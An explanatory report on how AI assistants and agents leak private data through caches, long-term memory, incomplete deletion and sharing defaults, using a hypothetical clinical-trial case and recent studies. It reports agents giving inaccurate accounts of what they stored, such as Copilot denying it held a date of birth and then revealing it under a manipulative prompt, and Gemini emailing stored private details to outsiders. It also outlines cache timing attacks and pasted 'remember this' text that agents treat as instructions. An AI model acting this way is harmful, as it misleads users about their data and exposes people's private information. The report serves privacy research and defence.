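Researchers have reconstructed prompts in conditions more favourable to the attacker. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Song and colleagues that recovered prompts, but it ran without network delays, let the attacker clear the cache, and needed more than 200 measurements on average for each token. Uzonyi summarises newer research in which Wu and colleagues reconstructed prompts from the shared caches of vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run models. OptiLeak uses machine learning to make reconstruction more efficient, while SafeKV and CachePrune are defences that limit which cached material different customers can share. The risk is therefore more than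 theoretical for a company that runs such software with a shared cache, but these results don't show that reconstruction would work on the commercial services where attempts failed.

Forms would probably be the easiest target, because most of the text is already known. Suppose an agent's prompts contain a patient's name followed by two pages of standard instructions. An attacker who knew the form could try different names. A wrong name would match the cached prompt only up to the name, but the right one would also match the two pages that follow, which should make a measurable difference. Gu and colleagues thought that known templates might make attacks easier but did not test this.

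Colleagues could in principle also test guesses about each other's prompts, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't separate the users within an organisation. The researchers suggest that companies set up separate organisations for groups that shouldn't see each other's data.

### Caches that match by meaning

Some caches store finished answers and return them for any question with a similar meaning. The software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. If the manager has asked "Which liver problems occurred in Trial 214?" and the colleague later asks "Did Trial 214 harm anyone's liver?", the software may give the colleague the manager's answer.

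A cache like this could expose much more than a prompt cache, because the colleague would receive the whole answer and wouldn't need to guess the manager's exact words. It could also confuse Trial 214 with Trial 241. This gives the manager a wrong answer if each user has a separate cache, but in a shared cache it may reveal a trial that the person asking didn't know about.

There is less evidence about these caches. Gu and colleagues expected them to be vulnerable to timing attacks too but did not audit any, and the earlier studies they cite worked mostly in simulated settings. As with cache keys that omit the user, the fix is to limit access by user, so the software should search only answers that the person asking is allowed to see.

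### When a search engine's copy outlives the original

Docs.com files could stay readable in search engines' caches after their owners had made them private, and an AI assistant that searches the web may also answer from such a copy. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reports that Lasso, an Israeli AI security company, found Microsoft Copilot returning material from one of Lasso's own GitHub repositories. Lasso had briefly made the repository public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had stored its contents during that time. Lasso had since set the repository to private, and its GitHub address returned a "page not found" error.

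According to Lasso, Copilot got private GitHub code from Bing's cache, not from its training data. This makes the problem easier to fix, because Microsoft can delete a cached copy without retraining a model. The title of the blog post *Private GitHub Data Lingers in Copilot Training* (2025), which quotes TechCrunch, is therefore misleading.

To measure how common the problem was, Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at any time in 2024 and searched Bing's cache for those that their owners had since deleted or made private. According to Lasso's post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it extracted 20,580 repositories from 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft itself. The repositories contained more than 300 passwords, keys and other secrets for services such as GitHub and OpenAI.

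The repositories also revealed the names of more than 100 internal software packages. An attacker could publish a malicious package under one of these names, and the company's systems might install it by mistake.

Lasso's (2025) count of "Sensitive Private GitHub Repositories" includes any repository that was public in 2024 and no longer is. Many owners probably published their code deliberately and later deleted an old project. The number of secrets is a better measure of harm, at roughly one for every 70 repositories. Lasso's figures don't show how many of these secrets still worked or whether anyone had misused them.

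Microsoft called the caching behaviour "acceptable", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. According to Best of AI's summary of TechCrunch's report, Lasso had contacted Microsoft in November 2024, and Microsoft rated the problem as low severity. In December, Bing stopped showing links to its cached pages, but Lasso found that Copilot could still reach them, so it could still quote them.

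Microsoft's rating is reasonable for code that its owner meant to publish, since anyone could have copied it while it was public. The rating is harder to defend for a repository that was briefly public by mistake, because few people may have seen it then, and Copilot made it available to everyone else afterwards. As with an uploaded transcript, the owner should change any exposed passwords, because copies may remain in caches or web archives.

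### Which kind of cache is most dangerous

The risk depends on whether someone can choose a target as well as on how much text gets out.

| Type of cache | Who could exploit it | How much text escapes | Evidence from deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response or session cache | Usually whoever happens to receive the wrong data | Titles, messages, billing details or whole answers | OpenAI's account of one confirmed fault; later reports leave the cause or the leak unconfirmed |
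| Prompt cache | A customer who shares the cache and can guess the opening | None directly; the attacker learns whether a guess was right | Controlled tests of commercial services, with random prompts |
| Cache that matches by meaning | Anyone who shares the cache and asks a similar question | Possibly a whole answer | Mostly simulations |
| Search engine's copy | Anyone who asks the assistant about the right page | Possibly whole files | Lasso's extraction of real repositories |

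Researchers have measured prompt caches the most carefully, but these caches seem the least likely to expose the patients in Trial 214, because an outsider would already need to know most of the prompt. An answer sent to the wrong person could reveal far more, but the recipient usually can't choose whose data arrives and may have no interest in it.

With a search engine's cached copy, an attacker can choose a target and read the full text. If the Trial 214 file had been public for an afternoon, someone could have retrieved its contents weeks later by asking an assistant about it by name. Unlike the other caches, a search engine's cache can hold only material that a crawler could once open.

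## Long-term memory and what deletion leaves

Most cache entries disappear within minutes or hours, but an agent may keep long-term memories for months. A detail from the Trial 214 file could therefore turn up in an unrelated task long after the manager has forgotten mentioning it.

### How an agent writes, finds and deletes memories

*Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on erasing agents' memories, describes the loop that memory software typically follows. For Trial 214, it could go like this:

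1. The manager writes, "The safety board is worried about Anna Berg's liver failure." The software searches for related older memories and gives them to a language model together with the new message.
2. The model selects what may be useful later and writes a short note, such as "Safety board concerned about Anna Berg's liver failure". It may also update an older note or summarise the whole session.
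3. The software stores the note under the manager's account, with an embedding so that it can search by meaning.
4. A month later, the manager asks for help with an email to a hospital. The software finds notes related to the request and adds them to the prompt, so Anna Berg's name may end up in the email.

The model reads old memories while writing new ones, so it can copy a detail from one memory into others. In one test on long sample conversations, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns.

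To delete a memory, the software removes the note and its entry in the search index. But the agent may have the same information in several places:

- The visible memory list is a page in the settings where the user can read and delete saved notes.
- Recall from past chats draws on old conversations directly, so a detail can come back even if it was never in the list. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes separate settings for saved memories and chat history.
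- Internal stores hold summaries, indexes and other records that the user can't open. Companies don't publish how these work, so outsiders have to question the agent and infer what it has stored.

### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT had created most saved memories without a request, although OpenAI's page describes them as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The study recruited 80 regular users who had obtained their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something.

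The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. The search terms they list are in English, although most of the participants lived in continental Europe. The other 96% may therefore include some entries that users requested, but many clearly were not requested. For example, a user who wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" got the memory "User likes Nirvana."

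OpenAI also said in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so most of these entries were consistent with its policy. The health information in 35% of participants' memories is harder to reconcile with that policy, because OpenAI said that ChatGPT shouldn't remember sensitive details unless the user asked. About 28% of all entries contained personal data as European law defines it. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

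### Testing five agents with invented people

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, including medical conditions, incomes and family histories. Their software then held about 3,800 sessions with the agents in June and July 2026.

In some accounts, the details appeared in ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, with no request to remember anything. In others, they appeared in pasted text that also contained phrases like "remember this", and the agent was asked to summarise or rewrite that text.

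The researchers questioned the agents in three memory settings: with everything kept, with past chats deleted but saved memories kept, and with both deleted. In each, they checked the visible memory list, asked what the agent remembered in general, and asked about every detail by name. They also tried more manipulative prompts, such as claiming to need an answer within 60 seconds.

The table shows the results when chats were deleted but saved memories were kept. A detail counts as stored if it appeared in the memory list or in an answer to a direct question. The counts were converted from the paper's percentages, and Replika's totals were calculated from its averages.

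| Agent | Stored after ordinary chats (of 83) | Shown in the memory list | Revealed by specific questions | Stored after pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 25 | 37 |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 29 | 54 |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 21 | 39 |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 40 | 39 |

### How much the memory lists left out

The paper's summary gives the gap between visible and stored memory as "around 20% on average". This is the average difference between the number of details revealed by specific questions and the number in the list, as a share of all 83 details. It is not the share of stored details that users could see, or the share that the lists left out. The difference was 21.2 percentage points after ordinary chats and 25.5 after pasted text.

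The gap looks larger in relative terms. After ordinary chats, the lists showed about 17 details per agent on average, roughly half of the 35 or so that specific questions revealed. Gemini and Copilot account for much of this because their lists showed none of the details. Claude's list contained as many details as its answers, but not all the same ones, since the different checks together found 26.

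The hidden details may have come from the deleted chats rather than a secret memory store. The researchers had deleted the chats before these tests, but a company may take weeks to clear them from its systems, and an agent might still have been able to draw on them. Either way, someone who checked ChatGPT's list would have missed many details that it could still repeat.

Asking the agent what information it has isn't reliable either. In one of the paper's examples, Copilot answered that it didn't have a persona's date of birth when asked directly, but gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt.

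### Accidental storage from pasted text

People often paste in emails and notes that contain words like "remember" or "save this", and the agent can treat these as instructions to itself even though they may be meant for somebody else. If the manager pasted a colleague's email saying "Remember that Anna Berg has left the trial" and asked for a shorter version, the agent might also save the fact about Anna Berg.

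Pasted text increased storage in four of the five agents. The largest increase was in Copilot, from 33 details to 54. After ordinary chats, Claude had stored none of the identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, but after pasted text it had stored half of them. The fifth agent, Replika, stored fewer details than before.

The pasted text put many details in a single message, while the ordinary chats spread them over 10 to 14 turns. Some of the increase may come from that difference rather than from the word "remember".

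### What the agents still knew after deletion

In the last setting, Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table below shows how often the agents gave the correct detail when asked for it by name. "Before" refers to results with the chats deleted but the saved memories kept. The last column averages the results for direct and manipulative questions across both kinds of account.

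| Agent | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |

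ChatGPT's results are the most worrying because deleting the saved memories after ordinary chats reduced its correct answers by only about a quarter. Its answers could still include a persona's ulcerative colitis and visa approval, which suggests that much of the information came from somewhere other than the saved memories.

Oddly, deletion in Copilot made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text. This may be because deletion failed or was slow on some accounts. Gemini's option to delete all memories wasn't available, so the researchers could only delete its chats and activity.

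### Whether the agents remembered or guessed

Jarin and colleagues gave their personas unusual details, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, so that lucky guesses would be unlikely. They used GPT-2 to check that the details were improbable. An agent that names the right illness almost certainly got it from the account.

This works less well for details with few possible answers. After deletion, ChatGPT correctly answered questions about relationship status and alcohol use, which an agent could sometimes guess. The researchers could have measured how often it guesses correctly by asking the same questions from an account that had never received the details, but the paper doesn't describe such a control.

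GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer contained the right detail. It agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 answers, which is accurate enough to support ChatGPT's rate of 26.7%. But Claude's rate of 0.6% is smaller than the judge's error rate, so the true rate could be zero. For Claude, the 5.0% after pasted text is stronger evidence for the paper's claim that all five agents leaked after deletion.

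The study used only two personas, so it can show that deletion sometimes fails but not how often it fails for ordinary users. The researchers also tested only free accounts.

### What the companies say about deletion

OpenAI normally clears deleted chats within 30 days, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for just as long, for safety and debugging. It warns that changes to memory can take time to take effect. The test after 48 hours shows that ChatGPT could still use information the user no longer saw, but it can't show that OpenAI broke its 30-day limit.

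Deleting one copy may not be enough, even after 30 days. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the information. They also have to remove it from the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. Jarin and colleagues describe deleting ChatGPT's chats and saved memories but don't mention the summary, so they may have missed a step, as a user easily could.

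According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat can still use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message. AI Toolbox (2026), a software vendor's blog, mentions an option called "Don't mention this again". The name suggests that ChatGPT will stop bringing something up, which isn't necessarily the same as deleting it.

Claude users likewise have to delete a memory separately from its chat. *FORGETMENOT* doesn't report a reply from any of the five companies.

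### Why deleting the original isn't enough

A deleted detail can survive in a summary made before the deletion. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, had the memory software copy it into a summary, and then deleted the original message. A single question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. Matching agents that had not received the code never produced it, which rules out guessing.

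The main result is unsurprising, because the researchers deliberately left a word-for-word copy in the summary. In a separate test, they stored only the parts of a code in different records, along with the rule for combining them. Three small models then rebuilt the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases. The agents recovered nothing when the software had a complete record of which summaries came from the deleted message and removed or rebuilt them all. Commercial products may not keep records this complete.

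A secret can also survive deletion even if nobody copied it, because the remaining memories may reveal it when combined. Suppose the manager deletes the message about Anna Berg's liver failure, but the agent still remembers that she was admitted on 3 March and that the trial's only admission that day was for liver failure.

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested deletion with 456 invented secrets hidden in long conversations. In one simple memory system, deleting the message that stated a secret reduced the share of secrets an agent could recover through its normal memory search from 91–95% to 57–60%. When the agent's model received all the relevant surviving records, it could still work out about 96–99% of the secrets.

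The researchers then let the agent delete ten more messages that seemed related. Across all the systems, the model could still work out 39% to 76% of the secrets from what was left. An agent that no longer answers a question may therefore just be failing to find the right records. The test was demanding because the researchers designed each secret to have several trails of evidence and gave the model exactly the records it needed, which an outsider would usually have to find.

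Sometimes the software itself keeps deleted text. *Forget the Lineage* examines the code of mem0, a package that gives agents long-term memory, and reports that version 2.2.1 copies a deleted memory's old text into a history table. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of a database and in backups.

Users often can't delete precisely what they want. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that ChatGPT users can't delete a single message without deleting the whole conversation.

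### When a memory reaches an outside recipient

Memory becomes more dangerous when the agent can send messages. Jarin and colleagues tested this on Gemini with all its memory switched on, using details it had stored from pasted text. They counted a detail as leaked if an outside recipient received it in an email and nobody had mentioned it in the current session.

Gemini leaked the requested detail in 31.9% of tests. Of the 83 details, 59 leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers leaked less often, at about 10%.

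The researchers call this a proof of concept. They assumed that adversarial or accidental prompts would trigger the emails, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Gemini adds private details to ordinary messages. The other four agents didn't send emails on their own during the experiments, so the experiments don't compare products on this.

### How memory leads users to reveal more

An agent's memory can also change what people tell it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with details from US census survey records. Each user had 80 sessions with an agent that could consult its memory and 80 with one that couldn't. A model then tried to infer 24 attributes, such as income and citizenship, from summaries of the sessions. The software summarised every session in both cases, so any difference in what the model could infer had to come from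 the conversations.

After 80 sessions, four models correctly inferred an average of 59.3% of the attributes with memory and 53.3% without it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same summaries, the figures were 66.3% and 58.5%.

The extra disclosures came from a loop in which the agent's use of remembered details prompted users to reveal more, which the software then saved. Suppose a user mentions that their shifts have changed. In a later session, the agent suggests a meal plan for someone who works nights. The user replies that this would help, especially on the hospital ward, and the software saves the new detail. The measurements fit this explanation. Users revealed details at nearly the same rate in their opening messages, with or without memory. After the agent replied, they revealed details in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without.

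Refusing to answer didn't reliably protect the simulated users. Uninsured users declined to discuss their health insurance status more often than insured users did. After a refusal, the model correctly identified uninsured users 41% of the time, up from 27%. It also became more likely to label insured users as uninsured.

As a simple countermeasure, the researchers told the agent not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user brought them up. In tests on two models, this cut correct inferences from 58% to 53%, the same as without memory. Helpfulness barely changed, and the agent's score for following on from earlier sessions fell only from 4.5 to 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.2 without memory. Removing identifying details from users' messages cut correct inferences to 49% but lowered that score to 3.3.

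The instruction removes only the extra disclosures that memory causes. A model could still infer about half of the attributes from the summaries, though it could have guessed some of them from what is common in the population.

A language model played the users in the simulation, and real people may react differently. In a pilot, Kaneko and colleagues asked eight people to use an agent for 30 sessions without stating eight chosen attributes. The model first inferred 31 attributes while memory was on and seven while it was off, and the difference went the same way for every participant. The pilot supports the simulation, but eight people are too few to establish the size of the effect.

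### People who share an account or an agent

ChatGPT and Claude attach memories to an account, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). This should keep strangers from retrieving the manager's memories, but it can't separate people who share a login. If the marketing colleague borrows the manager's account and asks, "What do you remember about me?", the agent may describe the manager's work on Trial 214.

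Some workplace agents share memories on purpose so that teammates can learn from each other's work. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of a research group with a shared knowledge base. One scientist runs crystallography experiments, and the agent saves the scientist's preferred methods and settings there. Another user later asks what the group has been doing. The agent answers from the shared notes and reveals an unpublished line of research.

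This example is hypothetical, but the mistake is plausible. The agent saved the notes because they were useful, and it couldn't tell which ones were confidential. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains that a memory search often selects notes by how closely their meaning matches the question, without checking who is allowed to read them. A customer support agent could retrieve billing notes meant only for the finance team.

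As with caches that match by meaning, the fix is to search only what the person asking is allowed to read, but summaries make this harder. If the agent puts the scientist's confidential settings and general laboratory advice in one note, the group can't share the advice without also sharing the settings.

*GateMem* (2026) tested shared memory in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 questions in total. In the medical scenarios, for example, a relative might be allowed to know the time of a patient's appointment but not the test results. The benchmark combines three measures into one score:

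score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

U is the share of legitimate questions that the agent answers properly, A is the share of access tests it fails, and F is the share of tests in which it fails to forget deleted information. An agent with U = 0.9, A = 0.2 and F = 0.2 would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. Multiplying the measures prevents an agent from scoring high by being very helpful while leaking, or by refusing everything.

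None of the tested methods did well on all three measures. Giving the model the entire history with every question often produced the best score but used many tokens. Methods that searched a memory store could use fewer, but they still revealed restricted or deleted information.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) reports low leakage in its own tests of shared memory, so a better design may help. However, all the users in those tests were invented, and the paper warns against using shared memory without access control and a privacy review.

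## What default settings do

A default setting is the option that applies when the user hasn't chosen one. Companies often promise that notes, chats or files are "private by default", but the phrase can refer to several different settings, and a product can be private in one respect and open in another.

Suppose the Trial 214 manager uses an AI note-taker in a meeting with the safety board. If the product's website promises "private by default", the manager might reasonably expect all of the following:

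- No link to the notes exists until the manager creates one.
- If there is a link, only people the manager has chosen can open it.
- Search engines may not list the page.
- The company deletes the notes after a while and doesn't reuse them, for example to train a model.

Separate defaults control whether a share link exists, who can open it, and how long the data is kept. A Claude chat had no share link until its owner clicked "Share", but anyone could then open a public link, and search engines listed some of the pages. Anyone could open a Grok permalink, even if the user had shared nothing. Some toolkits send traces to a monitoring service by default, and the service may keep a trace for over a year even if it has no public link.

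### Granola's notes

Granola is an app that listens to meetings through the user's computer and takes notes. Its home page, *The AI notepad for back-to-back meetings*, includes the promise "Private by default, easy to share if you choose". But in *PSA*, an April 2026 report for The Verge, Roth quotes the app's settings: "By default, your notes are viewable to anyone with the link."

Roth tested this by opening one of her own notes in a private browser window, without signing in. The page showed whose note it was and when Granola had created it. Roth couldn't read the whole transcript, but selecting a bullet point brought up a quotation from it, with an AI-written summary of that part of the conversation.

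Granola's home page and its settings can both be right. Sam Stephenson, a co-founder, told Roth that the app creates a link only when the user chooses to share, and that links are "invisible to search engines". By his account, Granola was private by default in that it created no link until the user shared and search engines did not list links, but it was not private by default in who could open a link.

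Roth's test confirms only that anyone could open the link. Stephenson said that search engines didn't index the links, and a LinkedIn user who had criticised the setting a year earlier also wrote this. Neither explains how Granola prevents indexing, and Anthropic's trouble with robots.txt and noindex suggests that the method matters.

Stephenson also said that people can never see full transcripts unless the user has explicitly shared a note with them. That gives some protection, but a single quotation can be the most sensitive part of a meeting. If a bullet point in the manager's notes read "Board concerned about liver toxicity", the quotation behind it might name Anna Berg.

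Granola's chief executive, Chris Pedregal, also uses "private by default" to mean that employers can't see their employees' notes. He told Platformer that chief executives regularly ask for access to all their employees' transcripts, that Granola refuses, and that "companies hate us for this". Keeping notes from an employer is valuable, but it doesn't stop a stranger with the link from reading them.

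Notes and transcripts stay on Granola's servers indefinitely unless someone deletes them or sets a period for deleting transcripts automatically, according to Granola's *Security privacy data FAQs*. The other defaults depend partly on the plan. Granola's *Sharing controls* describes large differences between what individuals and companies can change:

| | Free and Business plans | Enterprise plan |
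|---|---|---|
| Who sets link access | Each user | An administrator sets the widest access allowed |
| Effect of a change on existing notes | None | Applies to all of them |
| Use of anonymised data to improve Granola's models | On unless the user opts out | Off |

A user on a cheaper plan who read Roth's article and changed the default to "Private" would have protected only future notes. Older notes would have kept their link settings until the user changed each one. Opting out of training has a similar limit, because Granola can't guarantee that it didn't use the data before the user opted out.

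If an administrator on the Enterprise plan chooses "Restricted access", Granola stops generating share links on computers. The iPhone app still generates them, but recipients can't open them.

It is unclear whether the April default still applies. Granola's current FAQ page still says notes are private by default. It lists three levels of link access (only the user, the user's company, or anyone with the link) but doesn't specify which one the app preselects. In the week of 20 April, Granola (2026) added a globe icon that appears in the sharing menu when a link is public. The icon should help users who look at the menu before copying a link.

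Defaults also affect people who never see the settings. Granola can notify other meeting participants that it is taking notes, but these notices are off by default, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). The law firm's article describes a class action filed on 30 July 2026, which also objects to the training default. Granola had not answered the allegations when the firm wrote the article in August.

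### Google Meet's narrower audience

Google Meet's note-taker, "Take notes for me", puts its notes in a Google Doc and emails out a link. By default, the link goes to "Invited guests in your organization", according to Google's *New admin controls for "Take notes for me" sharing settings* (2026). A company's administrator can widen this to all invited guests or narrow it to the hosts. Hosts can change the audience for their own meetings unless the administrator prevents it.

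With the default audience, someone who finds the link in a forwarded email can't read the notes unless they have access to the document. The notes are also attached to the calendar event, but Google says people who can see the attachment can't necessarily open it.

The default may still share the notes with more people than the host expects, because "invited guests" means everyone on the calendar invitation, whether or not they attended. If the Trial 214 manager had invited the marketing colleague out of politeness, the colleague would receive the notes even after skipping the meeting, while an outside statistician who attended would not.

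Google kept the audience for meeting notes narrow but made note-taking more automatic. On 8 January, Google (2026) introduced an option, off by default, to start notes in every meeting a user hosts. In July, Google (2026) announced automatic notes for meetings of three or more people. This setting would be on by default for Business Standard and Business Plus plans and off for Enterprise plans. Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026) reports that the start date moved from 21 to 29 September. Users can override the setting.

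The change could create many records that nobody specifically requested. Google said in April that more than 110 million attendees had used the note-taker in a month, according to 9to5Google's *Google Meet adding in-person ‘Take Notes for me’ and Drive ‘projects’* (2026). Many of those attendees, though, may be on plans that the new default doesn't affect.

Granola, by contrast, doesn't start transcribing until the user clicks. Its April defaults created fewer notes, but many more people could open the ones that were shared. For the patients in Trial 214, Google's default audience seems safer, because most people who find a leaked Meet link can't use it.

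### How strongly defaults affect choices

The classic experiments on privacy defaults long predate AI agents. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked online panel members who had filled in a questionnaire whether the researchers could contact them about more health surveys.

In the first experiment, 277 people each saw one of four randomly assigned versions of a tick box. When the box started empty and read "Notify me about more health surveys", 48.2% agreed to further contact. When it started empty and read "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", 96.3% left it empty and so agreed.

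This near-doubling reflects more than the default, because the two versions also differed in wording. The other two versions used the same sentences with the box already ticked. If people had ignored the question, ticking the boxes in advance would have reversed the results, but 73.8% and 69.2% agreed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tick made some people notice they were making a decision.

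The second experiment separated wording from defaults more cleanly. It gave 235 people "Yes" and "No" buttons, sometimes with one preselected. The table shows how many agreed to further contact:

| Wording | No contact preselected | Nothing preselected | Contact preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

With either wording, agreement was about 30 percentage points higher when the default was contact than when it was no contact. People who had to choose for themselves answered much like those for whom contact was preselected. Most people were apparently willing to hear from the researchers, but the no-contact default kept many from saying so. More experienced internet users and more educated people were no less influenced by the default.

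The second experiment had only about 40 people for each version, so the individual percentages are imprecise. The participants had also volunteered for surveys, and a careless answer could lead to nothing worse than some unwanted email. The manager of a clinical trial might think harder before publishing patients' data.

*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the study with a plan registered in advance. It found that wording still affected consent but found no evidence that the default did. An attempt to show the same effect with organ donation also failed. FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed. The replication asked people to respond to scenarios, and they may pay more attention to an imagined choice than to a box at the end of a real questionnaire.

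A single failed replication matters less if many other studies agree. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. The choices ranged from organ donation to shopping and energy plans.

To put the results on one scale, the researchers calculated Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices they used an arcsine transformation. If p₁ is the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default, and p₂ the share when they have to opt in, the usual formula is:

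d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

For the 96.3% and 48.2% in the first experiment, d is about 2.75 − 1.53 = 1.22. Across the 58 datasets, d averaged 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average.

The effect varied widely around that average. The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. The researchers estimated that 98% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, contrasts this variation with an earlier description of default effects as "both powerful and law-like". Defaults affected consumer choices more than other kinds of choices, and environmental choices less. A company that changed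 its sharing default therefore couldn't count on a 27-point change in how people share.

The average could also be too high if researchers published their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, the average was too low. They estimated that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and that adding these would have raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

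Later critics found that publication bias was a serious problem in the wider research on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues had combined more than 200 nudge studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same studies with a statistical correction for unpublished failures and estimated an effect of 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

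The correction is a good reason to distrust the large averages, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect. The collection combined defaults with reminders, labels and other nudges, which may well be weaker. Defaults probably influence many people, but nobody can predict how much for a particular product. None of the experiments described here measured whether people exposed a confidential file.

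### Why people keep the default

Keeping a default takes no effort. To change the default link setting, a Granola user had to open a menu, go to the settings and find an option called "Default link sharing". Someone about to send notes to a waiting colleague may skip even these few steps.

People may also treat the default as advice. Johnson and colleagues suggest that users can assume that whoever wrote the question recommends the preselected answer. If a note-taking app offers "Anyone with the link" first, users may conclude that most people share notes this way and that it is safe. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects in studies where people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo they would be giving up.

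Finally, some people never notice that they have a choice. This probably happened to the Docs.com users who clicked "Save" without scrolling down to the visibility setting. The experiments suggest that inattention is only part of the explanation, since nearly half of the people who saw an empty "Notify me" box ticked it.

### Microsoft Power Apps in 2021

A default can mislead professional developers as well as ordinary users. In August 2021, the security company UpGuard reported that 47 organisations had exposed 38 million records through Microsoft Power Apps, a set of tools for building apps and websites with little programming. The organisations included American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself. The records included COVID-19 contact-tracing data, vaccination appointments and job applicants' Social Security numbers.

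Power Apps portals, the public websites built with these tools, could offer their data through a feed that other software could read. A developer who switched on the feed for a list of records also had to switch on "table permissions" to limit what each visitor could see. These permissions were off by default, and if the developer left them off, anyone could download the whole list from the feed's address without logging in.

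This was easy to miss because many portals were meant to be partly public. A vaccination website had to show the public where the clinics were and which times were free. It might also hold the names of people with appointments, and a developer looking at the ordinary pages would not have seen that those names were available through the feed.

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft in June 2021. Microsoft closed the report within days, saying the feature was working as designed. Its documentation did explain that developers had to enable table permissions. UpGuard then notified the affected organisations itself. Microsoft later released a tool for checking existing portals and turned table permissions on by default for new ones.

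Power Apps is the clearest case of a harmful default in this field because the exposures shared one product, one setting and one technical cause. Dozens of organisations with separate development teams made the same mistake, including Microsoft, which wrote the documentation. The default explains this better than carelessness by each team does, although Microsoft was right that the feature worked as documented.

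### Public defaults, private defaults and checkboxes

The incidents at other services don't fit together as neatly. They differ in how open the product was before the user did anything, and in how many steps the user took before strangers could read the data:

| Starting position | Service | What opened the data to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Docs.com, 2017 | A user saved a file and left the setting alone |
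| No access check on the data feed | Power Apps, 2021 | A developer switched on the feed and left table permissions off |
| Private | Trello | A user made a board public |
| Private, but a new link opens for anyone | Granola, April 2026 | A user created a link, which could then spread |
| Private, with search listing off | ChatGPT, July 2025 | A user created a link and ticked a box |

The table includes Granola because of its design. Roth showed how the setting worked but didn't report that a stranger had read anyone's notes.

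As the table shows, a Docs.com user could publish a file by overlooking a setting, whereas a ChatGPT user had to take some action, even if they misunderstood its effect.

The table can't show which design is safest, because we rarely know how many people used each one without a problem. If two services each exposed 10,000 confidential files, but users had uploaded a million files to one and 100 million to the other, the exposure rates would be 1% and 0.01%.

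Few sources give an exposure rate, but one is available for tl;dv, a service that records meetings. Heaton (2026), in *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them*, reports that a researcher who writes as BobDaHacker sampled 27,334 meetings and found that anyone could view more than 1,000 of them, or about 4%. These revealed 715 attendees' email addresses. Heaton doesn't say what tl;dv's default was or how many of the owners had wanted their meetings to be public, so we can't tell from this figure whether a default caused the exposure.

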